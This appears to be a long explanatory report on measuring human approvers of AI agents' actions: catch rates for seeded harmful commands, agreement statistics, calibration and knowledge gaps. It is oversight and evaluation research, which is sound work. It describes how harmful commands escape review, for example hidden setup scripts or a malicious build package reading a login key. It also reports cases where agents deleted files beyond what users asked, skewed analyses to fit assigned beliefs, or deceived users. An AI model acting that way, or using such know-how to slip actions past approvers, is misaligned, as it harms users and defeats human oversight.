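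In Anthropic's test, the only large one of clearly dangerous commands, testers caught 13.6% of them. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true rate for similar testers would be between about 12% and 16%, but the rate for programmers working on their own projects could be quite different. The higher range in the table is a guess based on Yan's approvers, who stopped 60% of overreach, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who stopped 45% to 76% of unsafe requests. Neither study tested plainly dangerous commands, and both showed people many more bad requests than they would normally see.

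### What this means for 1,000 requests

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. One approver catches 14% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did, and another catches 60%, as Yan's step-by-step approvers did. Both wrongly refuse 6% of the safe requests, as Yan's approvers did. A third approver approves everything.

| | 14% catch rate | 60% catch rate | Approves everything |
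|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Harmful requests allowed | 17 | 8 | 20 |
| Safe requests refused | 59 | 59 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 92.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% |
| Agreement with a similar approver | 88.5% | 88.0% | 100% |
| Chance that a similar approver also refuses a refused request | 6% | 15% | no refusals |

The last two rows assume that similar approvers refuse independently and are equally likely to refuse each request of a given kind. In practice, some requests look more suspicious than others, which would raise both figures.

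The approver who stops 12 harmful requests agrees slightly less often with a similar colleague than the one who stops three does. The person who approves everything has the highest overall accuracy and agreement, because 98% of the requests are safe. Agreement on refusals does distinguish the two approvers who read their prompts, but it is low for both because most of the requests they refuse are safe.

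The 6% rate of wrongful refusals is probably too high for coding. Claude Code users refuse about 30 of every 1,000 prompts, while the approvers in the example refuse 62 and 71. In the column for the 14% catch rate, the 6% comes from Yan's approvers and the 14% from a different group.

A more cautious approver would stop more harmful requests but would also refuse more safe ones and take longer. With the fullest prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught 76% of unsafe requests and refused 14% of safe ones. At those rates, an approver would stop 15 of the 20 harmful requests but also refuse 139 safe ones. Reviewing all 1,000 requests would take about nine hours at the volunteers' median of 33 seconds per decision, compared with a little over two hours at the pace of Yan's approvers.

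## Running a consistency test on a group of approvers

Published studies can't tell a company how often its own approvers agree with one another or stop a bad action. It can find out with a test in two parts. Approvers first rule separately on past requests from the company's logs, which measures agreement. The organisers then place a few harmful requests in the approvers' live work, which measures the catch rate. The steps are:

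1. Draw actions from the logs in three groups: routine, contested and harmful.
2. Write down the right answer for each action that has one.
3. Show each action to at least two approvers who can't see each other's verdicts.
4. Show each approver some of the same actions again after a delay.
5. Place seeded tests among real prompts, and make sure the harmful actions can't run.
6. Record the verdict, the reason, the approver's confidence and the time taken.

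A company with ten approvers might replay 120 actions, 80 of them contested. If three people judge each action, each approver would judge 36 actions plus 20 repeats, for a total of 56. That would take about half an hour at the pace of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers when shown the fullest prompt. Five seeded tests per approver would add 50 decisions on harmful actions across the group. Live prompts should look the same as usual, so the organisers should ask for reasons and confidence only in the replayed part.

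### Drawing the actions

The organisers should draw actions at random from many users and sessions. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* warns that choosing only high-quality cases, or only cases from particular clinics, can bias a test. Picking short, easily understood requests from agent logs would be a similar mistake, because people probably agree on them more often. Two people who won't take the test can sort the actions by asking whether the task called for each one.

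The test should include a larger share of contested actions than everyday work does, but any overall figure then needs reweighting. Suppose pairs of approvers agree 90% of the time on the 40 routine actions and 60% of the time on the 80 contested ones. Agreement across the whole test is 70%. If only 5% of logged requests are contested, agreement in everyday work would be 88.5%.

Logs usually contain few harmful requests, so the organisers will have to write some, modelled on past incidents. These test requests belong in the approvers' live work, where they can stay rare. If they were frequent, approvers would catch a larger share of them than they normally would. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one,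 but 30% when only 1% did.

### Replayed and live prompts

Replaying a request lets several people judge the same prompt, but they have no project at stake and know that nothing will run. A live prompt has real consequences but normally reaches only one person.

In *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, one psychiatrist interviewed a person claiming disability benefits, three others watched the video, and all four independently rated the claimant's capacity for work. A company could similarly save a live approval prompt and the user's decision, then show the prompt to other approvers. The user may know things about the task that the others don't, so the saved prompt should include the instructions and the agent's earlier steps.

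Replays can also uncover a real problem that nobody noticed at the time. Someone outside the test should be ready to deal with it.

### Why approvers should judge some actions twice

When two approvers disagree, they may have different standards, or one of them may have been careless that day. Giving each approver some of the same cases twice helps to separate these explanations, but researchers seldom do it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing that found only 56 reporting how often annotators agreed with their own earlier answers. One researcher interviewed for the paper said of this kind of check, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

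Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, measured how often clinicians agreed with themselves and with each other while testing an AI agent that sorts patients' home readings of blood pressure, oxygen and weight by urgency. Six clinicians sorted 500 readings into four levels, from "emergency" to "not an issue", with three clinicians judging each reading independently. Clinicians matched their own earlier verdicts on 75.8% of repeated readings, while two clinicians judging the same reading agreed 59.7% of the time.

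The two percentages may not measure the same thing. Each clinician judged 20 readings, apparently five times each. The paper describes 75.8% as pairwise agreement, but its table counts whole readings, 91 out of 120. This suggests that a reading counted only if all five verdicts matched, which is harder than getting two to match. If so, any two verdicts by one clinician on the same reading matched between 78% and 90% of the time, depending on how the verdicts split on the other 29 readings.

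On either interpretation, the clinicians agreed with themselves considerably more than with one another, so much of their disagreement probably came from lasting differences between them. One clinician called 0.8% of readings emergencies, while another called 16.0% emergencies. Without the repeats, an organiser could have mistaken these differences for inattention and told everyone to take more care.

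Kim and colleagues' study is less useful for judging individuals. One clinician matched their earlier verdict on only 11 of 20 readings (55%), but the 95% interval is wide, from 34% to 74%. The study also doesn't state how long the clinicians waited between repeats, and people who remember their earlier verdict will look more consistent. Researchers should describe this wait, according to a checklist for agreement studies reprinted in *Handheld Dynamometer for Hamstring Strength Test Using Two Different Hand Placements/Methods*.

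The percentages themselves won't apply to approvers, because four levels leave more room for disagreement than a choice between allowing and refusing. When Kim and colleagues merged the four levels into two, the clinicians' average agreement with the AI agent rose from 62.1% to 83.5%.

Harvey and colleagues found no accepted rule for how long to wait before the repeat. Two to four weeks seems reasonable for approvers, since most will have forgotten a routine request by then and the company's policy is unlikely to have changed. The repeated requests should be mixed in with new ones.

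The recorded reasons help explain the disagreements that remain. Harvey and colleagues distinguish four causes of disagreement: people don't follow the instructions, the instructions don't settle the case, the case contains too little information, or the judgment depends on personal values. An approver who reverses their own verdict may just have made a mistake. If two approvers stick to opposite verdicts and each cites the company's policy, the policy is probably unclear. Managers can easily blame the wrong cause. Harvey and colleagues describe annotation managers who responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting many annotators' work and refusing to pay for it, although the task itself was more likely the problem.

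### Making seeded tests safe and believable

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose seeded tests for people who approve the actions of banks' agents. The system would periodically insert a wrong but harmless proposal and block it before it took effect. Another method is to change only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did in its test.

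The organisers also have to plan what happens after the approver answers. If they have swapped the text of a real prompt, a Yes must not run the real command, which the approver never saw, and the agent must not receive a No to something it never proposed. The simplest solution is to discard the answer and show the real prompt next. Choosing "Don't ask again" on a swapped prompt must not save a rule.

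Airports have long used seeded tests, in which software adds pre-recorded images of weapons and bombs to X-rays of passengers' belongings. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from one European airport. After correcting for how they chose the images, they found that 34% looked unrealistic, because the weapon was in an impossible position or in a place where no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays but only 8% for bags.

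An attentive approver may guess that a seeded command is a test if it looks out of place, such as a request to wipe the whole disk from an agent working on a web form. A command that deletes old log files but names the wrong folder is more believable, and the approver has to read the details to notice the mistake.

People who score well on such tests may still miss real threats. Screeners at the airport in the study caught 88% of the projected images, while *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners. The figures come from different settings, so they don't show that the airport's result was wrong, but they are a good reason to vary the tests.

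The organisers should normally wait until the end of a round to tell approvers how they did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier set of seven experiments in which the only change that helped people find rare targets was a burst of frequent targets with feedback. That change also caused more false alarms. Immediate feedback could therefore train the approvers during the test and change what the test measures.

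### What to tell approvers

Approvers who know they are being tested may behave differently, as some English boards seem to have done in the Shared Ethical Debate exercises. Keeping the test completely secret would avoid this, but staff who find out may stop trusting their employer.

A reasonable compromise is to announce that seeded tests will take place over the next three months, without saying when or what they will look like. Angell and colleagues similarly got the boards' consent before sending them unlabelled dummy applications. The announcement will probably make people more careful at first, so the organisers should compare early results with later ones.

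Whoever runs the test should also say beforehand whether the results can affect anyone's job. At many airports, screeners who score below a minimum on projected images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. A company would need far more than five tests per person to justify doing the same.

### Who sets the right answers

The test's correct answers should not be set by a majority vote of the approvers taking it. In Yan's experiment, such a vote would have marked the unrequested call to the airport as correct. Kim and colleagues used a majority vote as their main standard, but all three clinicians had agreed on only 42.8% of readings. Because each clinician's own verdict counted towards that majority, the researchers also compared each clinician with the other two who had judged the same reading. They could do this only where those two agreed, which excluded 36% to 46% of each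 clinician's readings.

Yan avoided the problem in the simulated day by writing the tasks and the agent's actions together and deciding in advance which actions the tasks required. With real logs, two or three people who know the systems and the policy can make that decision independently before anyone takes the test. In a separate part of Yan's work, three people independently labelled 120 software tools and agreed, with a kappa of 0.89, on whether a tool affects anyone or anything beyond the user's own environment. People will probably agree less on whether an action is acceptable, because that depends on more than what the tool does.

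If these experts still disagree after discussing an action, the organisers should treat it as having no right answer. It should still count towards agreement and repeat agreement, but not accuracy. The organisers should also report how many such actions there were, because a high accuracy score means less if the experts could agree on only half the actions.

### How many seeded tests are enough

Suppose the ten approvers catch seven of their 50 seeded tests, or 14%, about the same as Anthropic's testers. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for a catch rate p measured in n tests:

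(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

With p = 0.14 and n = 50, this is

(0.178 ± 0.104) / 1.077 = 0.07 to 0.26

The approvers might catch as few as 1 in 14 harmful requests or as many as 1 in 4. This range narrows slowly as the number of tests grows.

| Seeded tests | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 (15%) | 5% to 36% |
| 50 | 7 (14%) | 7% to 26% |
| 200 | 28 (14%) | 10% to 19% |
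| 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 12% to 16% |

Fifty tests are enough to show that these approvers miss most harmful requests, but too few to show whether training helped. If they caught 14 of 50 in the next round, twice as many as before, the improvement could still be due to chance. The company would need about 130 tests in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 28%.

Keeping the tests rare also takes time. If one prompt in 100 is a test, 50 tests require 5,000 prompts, or 500 per approver. A programmer who is asked to approve every command might get through that many in a few days, but it could take months if an automated check handles most requests. In that case, the company may have to test more often and accept that the catch rate will probably look too high.

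### Why many verdicts from few approvers count for less

The interval from 7% to 26% assumes that each result is independent. That would be reasonable if 50 people each took one test. When ten people take five tests each, someone who never reads prompts will miss all five, so the last four misses add little information beyond the first.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, between results from the same person. It is 0 if one result doesn't help to predict the next, and 1 if each person either catches every test or misses every test. If each person takes m tests, the results are worth about as much as

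total tests / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, the 50 tests count for 50 / 2.2, or about 23, and the interval widens to roughly 5% to 33%. Giving the same ten people more tests has limited value, because however many they take, the results can never count for more than 10 / 0.3, or about 33.

This matters if the ten approvers are a sample of a larger workforce. Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*, advise researchers to decide at the start whether the people they test are the only ones who do the job or a sample of those who do. If the ten are the company's only approvers, more tests per person will keep improving the estimate for the group.

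A hundred prompts from one coding session are less informative than a hundred from different sessions, because many prompts from the same session will be nearly the same request. Gerke and colleagues describe a similar problem in a student's project in Denmark, where all 2,625 measured spots came from five blood vessels in three patients. They suggest that fewer spots from more vessels and patients would have been better, though less practical.

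### How these tests go wrong

Reviewers who see a model's verdict first may simply endorse it. For *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), one of the two authors rated how reversible the actions of 148 agent tools were. For 139 of the tools, this author approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. Some of the AI's suggestions were wrong, including one that overlooked a browser tool's option to save its output to a file. Waghmare and Sufi therefore report no kappa and don't claim independent agreement. When researchers are less open about how they got their ratings, warning signs include verdicts arriving in batches and reviewers repeating the model's mistakes. Hiding the model's verdict on some cases would show how much it influences reviewers.

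A model's reasoning can also sway reviewers. Kim and colleagues asked two physicians to review 17 readings that the agent had rated much more serious than most clinicians had. Both physicians could see the agent's full reasoning. One judged its concern at least partly justified in 15 cases, and the other in 16. The agent may well have been right, but the study didn't test whether the physicians would have agreed without seeing its reasoning.

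Researchers can also make agreement look perfect by discarding every case on which people differ. In *StreamVibe*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) had four reviewers check examples for a test of video assistants and kept only those that all four approved. This is a sensible way to build a clean test for a model, but it would remove the most important cases from a test of approvers. Yan's 34 step-by-step approvers were not unanimous on any of the seven overreach actions, so this rule would have deleted all seven. A report may have this fault if it gives the final number of cases but not the starting number.

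Kappa can be zero despite near-perfect agreement when a test contains too few harmful cases. In *ragR* (2026), for example, two annotators disagreed on only one of 30 statements, yet their kappa was zero. The number of harmful cases and refusals is therefore worth checking before any agreement score.

A single agreement figure can also hide one unusual reviewer. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement fell from 0.62 to 0.39 in the round when a new annotator joined two experienced ones. The new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the other two. Pairwise figures showed that the newcomer had low agreement with both colleagues. Such figures show organisers whose standards they need to discuss, but don't prove that reviewer wrong.

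*CUA-SWE* (2026) reports agreement more usefully, with a separate figure for each question. Two reviewers labelled the same 32 runs of an agent that edits software, and their agreement was measured before they settled their differences. They always agreed on whether the agent had looked at the relevant part of the screen, but agreed less often on how it interpreted what it saw. The paper treats the less reliable labels as exploratory and discloses that the second reviewer had already seen summaries of earlier results. Organisers of an approver test can likewise give separate figures for each kind of action and each pair of approvers.

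### Signals from everyday use

Between rounds of testing, a company can monitor its approvers. Hsu and colleagues suggest tracking how long approvals take and how often people edit or refuse what the agent proposes. In their draft, they count an agent as more autonomous than its settings indicate if its approvers accept everything by reflex.

None of these signals shows whether the verdicts are right. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* lists four possible results of a screening decision: stopping a real threat, missing one, stopping a harmless bag, or letting a harmless bag through. A refusal rate combines correct refusals with needless ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful. An approver who refuses 18 of them and 12 safe requests has a refusal rate of 3%, and so does one who refuses 30 safe requests and approves all 20 harmful ones.

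Approval time is also a poor measure of quality. Of the six clinicians in Kim and colleagues' study, the fastest took a median of seven seconds per reading and the slowest took 28. The fastest gave consistent verdicts on 17 of 20 repeated readings, compared with 12 for the slowest, and matched the other clinicians' shared verdicts more often (78% against 67%). Six clinicians are too few to show that speed is harmless, but the result is a reason for a company not to rank approvers by how long they take. Another reason is that an approval may be slow only because the approver left their desk.

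Edits are better evidence that someone read the request, although a person can correct an email's wording and still miss that it is going to the wrong customer. Many permission prompts don't let people edit the action.

All three signals can also change because the agent has changed, so the rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues found on GitHub is hard to interpret. A new round of seeded tests can help show whether approvers have stopped reading, because the organisers control how many harmful requests it contains.

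## When approvers lack the knowledge the action calls for

Even careful approvers make mistakes when they don't know enough to judge an action. They may not know what a command does, what the action means in the field it affects, or what the user wanted. These gaps can lead approvers to disagree, or lead a whole group to agree on the wrong decision.

### Commands, fields and intentions

*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes a class exercise in which students decided whether to authorise agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. One student saw the setting `persistence=true` but did not realise that it meant the agent would keep running in the background. People who don't understand a command probably judge it by its appearance. Most will allow a command that looks routine, and so agree with one another,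 but if it is long and full of symbols, cautious people may refuse it while trusting people allow it.

An approver can also understand a request without knowing enough to judge it. Suppose an agent asks to delete a company's invoices from more than three years ago. Everyone understands the request, but perhaps only the accountants know that the company still has to keep those invoices. Such knowledge tends to depend on people's jobs, so accountants would mostly agree among themselves, as would programmers, but the two groups would disagree.

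Approvers may also not know what the user intended. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes an agent that deleted files when the user had asked it to archive them. Another agent deleted all of a project's code when the user wanted it to remove only the files it had created. The user could have spotted either mistake from a clear approval prompt. A colleague covering for the user might not have, because some tasks do require deleting files. Colleagues in that position have to guess what the user wanted, and those who guess differently will give different verdicts.

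Explaining the command and the task does not remove all disagreement. Yan's lay participants received explanations of both in everyday language and still disagreed about most of the overreaching actions.

### What a short command can hide

Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and come mostly from GitHub.

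One example is `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever code is in the file `setup.py`. A file with that name usually installs software, so the request looks routine. But, as with `npm test`, the prompt doesn't show the code, which could also delete a folder or send passwords to a stranger. An experienced programmer knows this and may open the file before answering, but someone who doesn't know Python has no reason to.

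Even an approver who opens the file may miss the danger. The study also describes an agent that runs `cargo build`, a standard command for building software, on a project that relies on a malicious package. The package's build script reads the user's private login key and changes their command-line settings. A programmer who read only the project's own code would find nothing wrong.

In another example, the user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a small script and included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files directly. A user who didn't know the command could easily think the option covered only this file.

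The count of 31 is somewhat uncertain because an AI agent assigned the causes, although the researchers defined the labels by analysing 100 reports themselves and reviewed the ones the agent assigned. Still, the examples show that some knowledge gaps come as much from what the prompt leaves out as from what the approver doesn't know. This fits Salerno and colleagues' finding, from interviews and a survey, that practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can observe, such as outputs, file changes and logs.

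### How shared ignorance raises agreement

Suppose approvers who understand a harmful command refuse it 90% of the time, and those who don't understand it refuse it 10% of the time. If nobody understands it, two approvers agree with probability

0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82

If all approvers understand the action, two picked at random agree 82% of the time. If half of them understand it, the overall refusal rate is 50% and two approvers picked at random agree only 50% of the time.

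A company that trained half its approvers could therefore see agreement fall from 82% to 50% while its catch rate rose from 10% to 50%. A manager who looked only at agreement would think the training had failed.

Few experiments have shown experts and lay people the same agent actions. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested whether people noticed when an agent was deceiving them. In scenarios involving code, IT professionals noticed the deception less often than general users did, though at most about one in seven people in either group noticed. The study attributes this gap to professionals using their knowledge to judge the agent's output while trusting its process. The gap is weak evidence that expertise does harm, since one of the professionals' rates, 9.1%, could be a single person out of 11. But nearly everyone missed the deception, so agreement within each group must have been high.

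People can also agree because they rely on the same source. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that people with less investment expertise moved further towards an AI's advice than people with more. If approvers who don't understand a request all accept the agent's explanation of it, they will all give the verdict the agent proposed.

### Experts who disagree

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but opposing beliefs, for instance about whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. The agents tended to report results that matched their assigned beliefs.

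The researchers then picked 40 of these analyses at random, ten on each of four questions. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field reviewed each one, without knowing that an AI had produced it. They read a summary with roughly the detail of a typical publication, covering the choice of data, the model and the control variables. They then said whether the analysis contained an error so serious that its estimate should not be trusted.

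The reviewers passed analyses 69% of the time on average, and their mean AC1 was 0.30. Miao and colleagues chose AC1 because most analyses passed. Working backwards, chance agreement in the AC1 formula is 2 × 0.69 × 0.31, or 0.43, so the reviewers must have agreed on roughly

0.43 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.43) = 0.60

of pairs. That is about the same as the estimate for contested agent actions. It also implies that all three reviewers agreed on only about 16 of the 40 analyses. Kappa would be about 0.06.

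A lack of statistical training can't explain this. The reviewers may have had different ideas of what counts as a serious error, or wanted details that the summaries left out. Some may also have lacked knowledge of the field, since they were trained in methods and not necessarily in immigration research or nutrition. The study had no untrained reviewers for comparison, so training may still have helped. Software developers also share a trade, but the ones Wu and colleagues surveyed differed widely in how much autonomy they gave agents.

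Experts agreed much more in *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps. Three specialists in the safety of such agents judged 24 permission requests under a written rule that an agent should get only the access its task requires. They agreed on whether to grant access about 96% of the time (kappa 0.87), but only 75% of the time when they used finer categories. One request stayed ambiguous even with the rule, because an agent looking up a contact doesn't strictly need access to phone calls, but the user may well want to call the person next.

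Much of the difference is probably because the specialists had a rule to apply, while the statisticians had to decide for themselves how bad an error must be. The permission requests may also have been easier to judge.

### Boards that judge outside their field

People have long complained that ethics boards rule on matters they don't understand. In a survey published in 1978 and summarised by the National Academies, Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum interviewed more than 2,000 researchers and over 800 board members at 61 American institutions. They asked whether boards, at least to some extent, made judgments they were not qualified to make.

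| Group | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Board members from behavioural and social science | 21% |
| Board members from biomedicine | 28% |
| Biomedical researchers | 43% |
| Behavioural and social science researchers | 49% |

Some of this criticism probably reflects irritation, since boards that asked for more changes were less popular. "At least to some extent" is also easy to agree with, and at least 96% of every group thought the reviews had protected participants to some extent. But the board members' answers are harder to dismiss, because the members had no application at stake and were describing their own committees.

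Today the complaint that research ethics boards lack expertise often concerns AI and data research. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) examined 38 studies found in searches in early 2022. Only a minority of the studies reported a general lack of expertise on boards. Problems came up more often in unfamiliar areas, including data science and new technologies. Members without scientific training tended to concentrate on the consent form and rely on the scientists for the rest. A board can therefore vote unanimously on a study's design when only one or two members have judged it.

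*Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* (Haule, Mloka and Aboud, 2026) reports interviews with 25 members and staff from ten Tanzanian ethics boards. The head of one board's secretariat said staff could check whether forms were complete, but that judging whether an algorithm was fair or biased was "beyond our current capacity". Only one of the 15 members interviewed worked in information technology, and the boards often relied on outside experts.

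Participants in *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* described regulators who delayed some AI tools while other tools escaped scrutiny, and review boards that were too cautious. *Synthetic data and ELSI-focused computational checklists* found that biomedical professionals in the United States, including some responsible for oversight, knew little about synthetic data (artificial data made to resemble real records). These studies provide evidence about what people know or think they know, but none sent the same AI protocol to several boards, so they don't show how much a lack of expertise affects agreement.

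### Whether boards need rules or expertise

Moore and Donnelly (2018) argue in *The job of 'ethics committees'* that boards should check only whether research complies with an established code, instead of judging whether it is ethically acceptable. They think this is more practical and more open, and that it keeps the power to write the rules separate from the power to apply them. Boards would then need a different name and a different kind of expertise.

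The philosopher Julian Savulescu wants research ethics boards to become more expert. He attributes the death of Ellen Roche, a participant in an American study, to the failure to require a systematic review of earlier research. A code could require such a review, but someone on the board would still have to know whether the researchers had done it properly.

In *Reviewing code consistency is important*, Trace and Kolstoe broadly agree with Savulescu, though for different reasons. They found that English boards followed the existing guidance haphazardly. In five of the Shared Ethical Debate exercises, the boards made no explicit reference to the Health Research Authority's guidance, although it covered the topics they were discussing. Boards also kept judging the science, even though under official guidance additional scientific review was not their task.

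Trace and Kolstoe, who have both sat on such boards, think boards have to do this because badly designed studies often reach them and nobody else would stop those studies. But most members are not specialists in the research they review, and they go by a general "feel" that comes from reading many similar applications. Trace and Kolstoe ask whether it is time for professional boards. They offer no evidence that professionals would agree more often, and Miao and colleagues' statisticians disagreed with one another, which is a reason to doubt that they would.

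*The goodness of ethics in research ethics review* accepts that boards would contradict one another less if they only applied regulations, but considers inconsistency a fairly small drawback compared with the value of ethical judgment. Schaefer (2016), in *Code-consistent ethics review*, proposes a compromise in which the code can require a board to reject a study but never to approve one. Members otherwise use their own judgment, because no code can cover every case in which a payment might be exploitative or a risk too high. Boards would then agree on clear breaches of the code and could still differ on everything else.

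A company could do the same with its approvers, forbidding some actions outright and leaving the rest to their judgment. However, approvers need to recognise a forbidden action to refuse it. A rule against reading passwords is little use to an approver who doesn't know that `python3 setup.py` might read them.

### When the model knows more than the approver

An approver may know less than the agent or the automated check that reviews the agent's requests. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people and an AI each did alone and how well they did together. In nearly all of them, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision.

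The analysis found that when people were better than the AI, people and AI together outperformed either alone, scoring on average 0.46 standard deviations (Hedges' g) above people alone. When the AI was better, people and AI together scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
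| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI over their own judgment, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong moments. This is plausible, but the experiments were not designed to test it.

Those experiments date from before mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. People with AI help did better than people alone. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI help did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Excluding outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each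 stage, so some errors may remain.

The harm a less knowledgeable approver can do depends on what they can overrule. If either the person or the automated check can stop an action, the worst an uninformed person can do is refuse safe requests. But if Anthropic's testers had been able to overrule the check and had given the same answers, only the 137 dangerous commands that both refused would have been stopped, or 13%, compared with 89% for the check alone. People might take more care if they knew the check had objected, but the test did not cover that.

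### Telling a knowledge gap from carelessness

The pattern of an approver's mistakes in a seeded test is better evidence of whether they lack knowledge or are careless than any single harmful action they allow. Someone who doesn't understand a type of command will tend to miss it every time and still catch other harmful actions, while a careless person's mistakes will be scattered and will probably increase late in a long session. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, which looks more like carelessness, since people don't forget what a command does within a session. But they also missed about 83% of the early ones, and either cause could explain that.

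Repeating cases is of limited help, because an approver who misunderstands a command will give the same wrong answer both times, and so will one who approves everything.

A better method is to show the approver the missed action again after the test, give them plenty of time, and add information one piece at a time. The approver should say what they think the action would do before they learn anything new.

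| When the approver changes to a refusal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| On seeing the same prompt again, with more time | Carelessness |
| After learning what the command does | Didn't understand the command |
| After learning what the effect means, such as a breach of tax rules | Didn't know the field |
| After seeing the user's instructions | Didn't know what the user wanted |
| Never | A different standard, or a doubtful answer key |

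If several approvers change their minds only after seeing the user's instructions, the prompt probably should have included them. But some of the clinicians in the last row consistently called more patient readings emergencies than others did, and more facts about each reading might not have changed that.

Being asked to look again is a hint that something was wrong, so the organisers should also include some safe actions that the approver allowed and count how many of those the approver now refuses.

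## Checking whether approvers' confidence matches their accuracy

Approvers who can tell which of their verdicts are likely to be wrong can pass those requests to someone who knows more. This depends on calibration, the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated approver is right on about 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence. But when people checking an agent's work miss an error, they are often highly confident in their verdict.

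### Measuring calibration

In a consistency test, a percentage is a more useful statement of confidence than a phrase such as "fairly sure". With two possible verdicts, 50% means a guess and 100% means certainty. The organisers group the verdicts by stated confidence and work out what share of each group was right. The table shows this calculation for ten invented verdicts.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Total squared error |
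|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 1.65 |
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 0.67 |
| 60% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.52 |
| All | 10 | 6 | 60% | 2.84 |

This approver is overconfident, with an average confidence of 78% but only 60% of verdicts right.

The Brier score measures how well confidence matches accuracy by averaging the squared gap between the approver's confidence and the outcome, with a right verdict counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A right verdict given with 90% confidence adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The ten verdicts add up to 2.84, so the score is 0.28. Lower is better, and this approver scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

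If the approver had said 60% every time, the score would be 0.24. Their calibration would be perfect, but their confidence wouldn't help identify which four verdicts were wrong. If they had said 90% for the six right verdicts and 50% for the four wrong ones, the score would be 0.11. Their confidence would be far more useful, even though their calibration would be poor because none of the 50% verdicts is right. Organisers should therefore look at the groups as well as the score.

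They also need many more than ten verdicts. With three right out of five, the true share could be anywhere from 23% to 88%.

The mix of requests also affects these scores. If 2% of requests are harmful, someone who approves everything with 98% confidence is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.02, but stops none of the harmful ones. Scoring the harmful requests separately reveals this, because the same person's Brier score on them is 0.96.

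### A display that raised confidence in missed errors

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues from Microsoft and the University of Washington tried to make it easier to check the work of a computer-using agent, which carries out tasks in a web browser. They report three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people used the agent's existing display, a long log of steps with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of the people noticed.

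The second study compared three ways of summarizing an agent's finished work. People identified 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when they saw a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

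For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display. Twelve new people each checked eight answers, four with each display, and half the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Original display | New display | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
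| Confidence when people missed the error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size here is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples. People found errors 41 seconds faster with the new display, and the standard deviation of those times was about 62 seconds. Dividing gives 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

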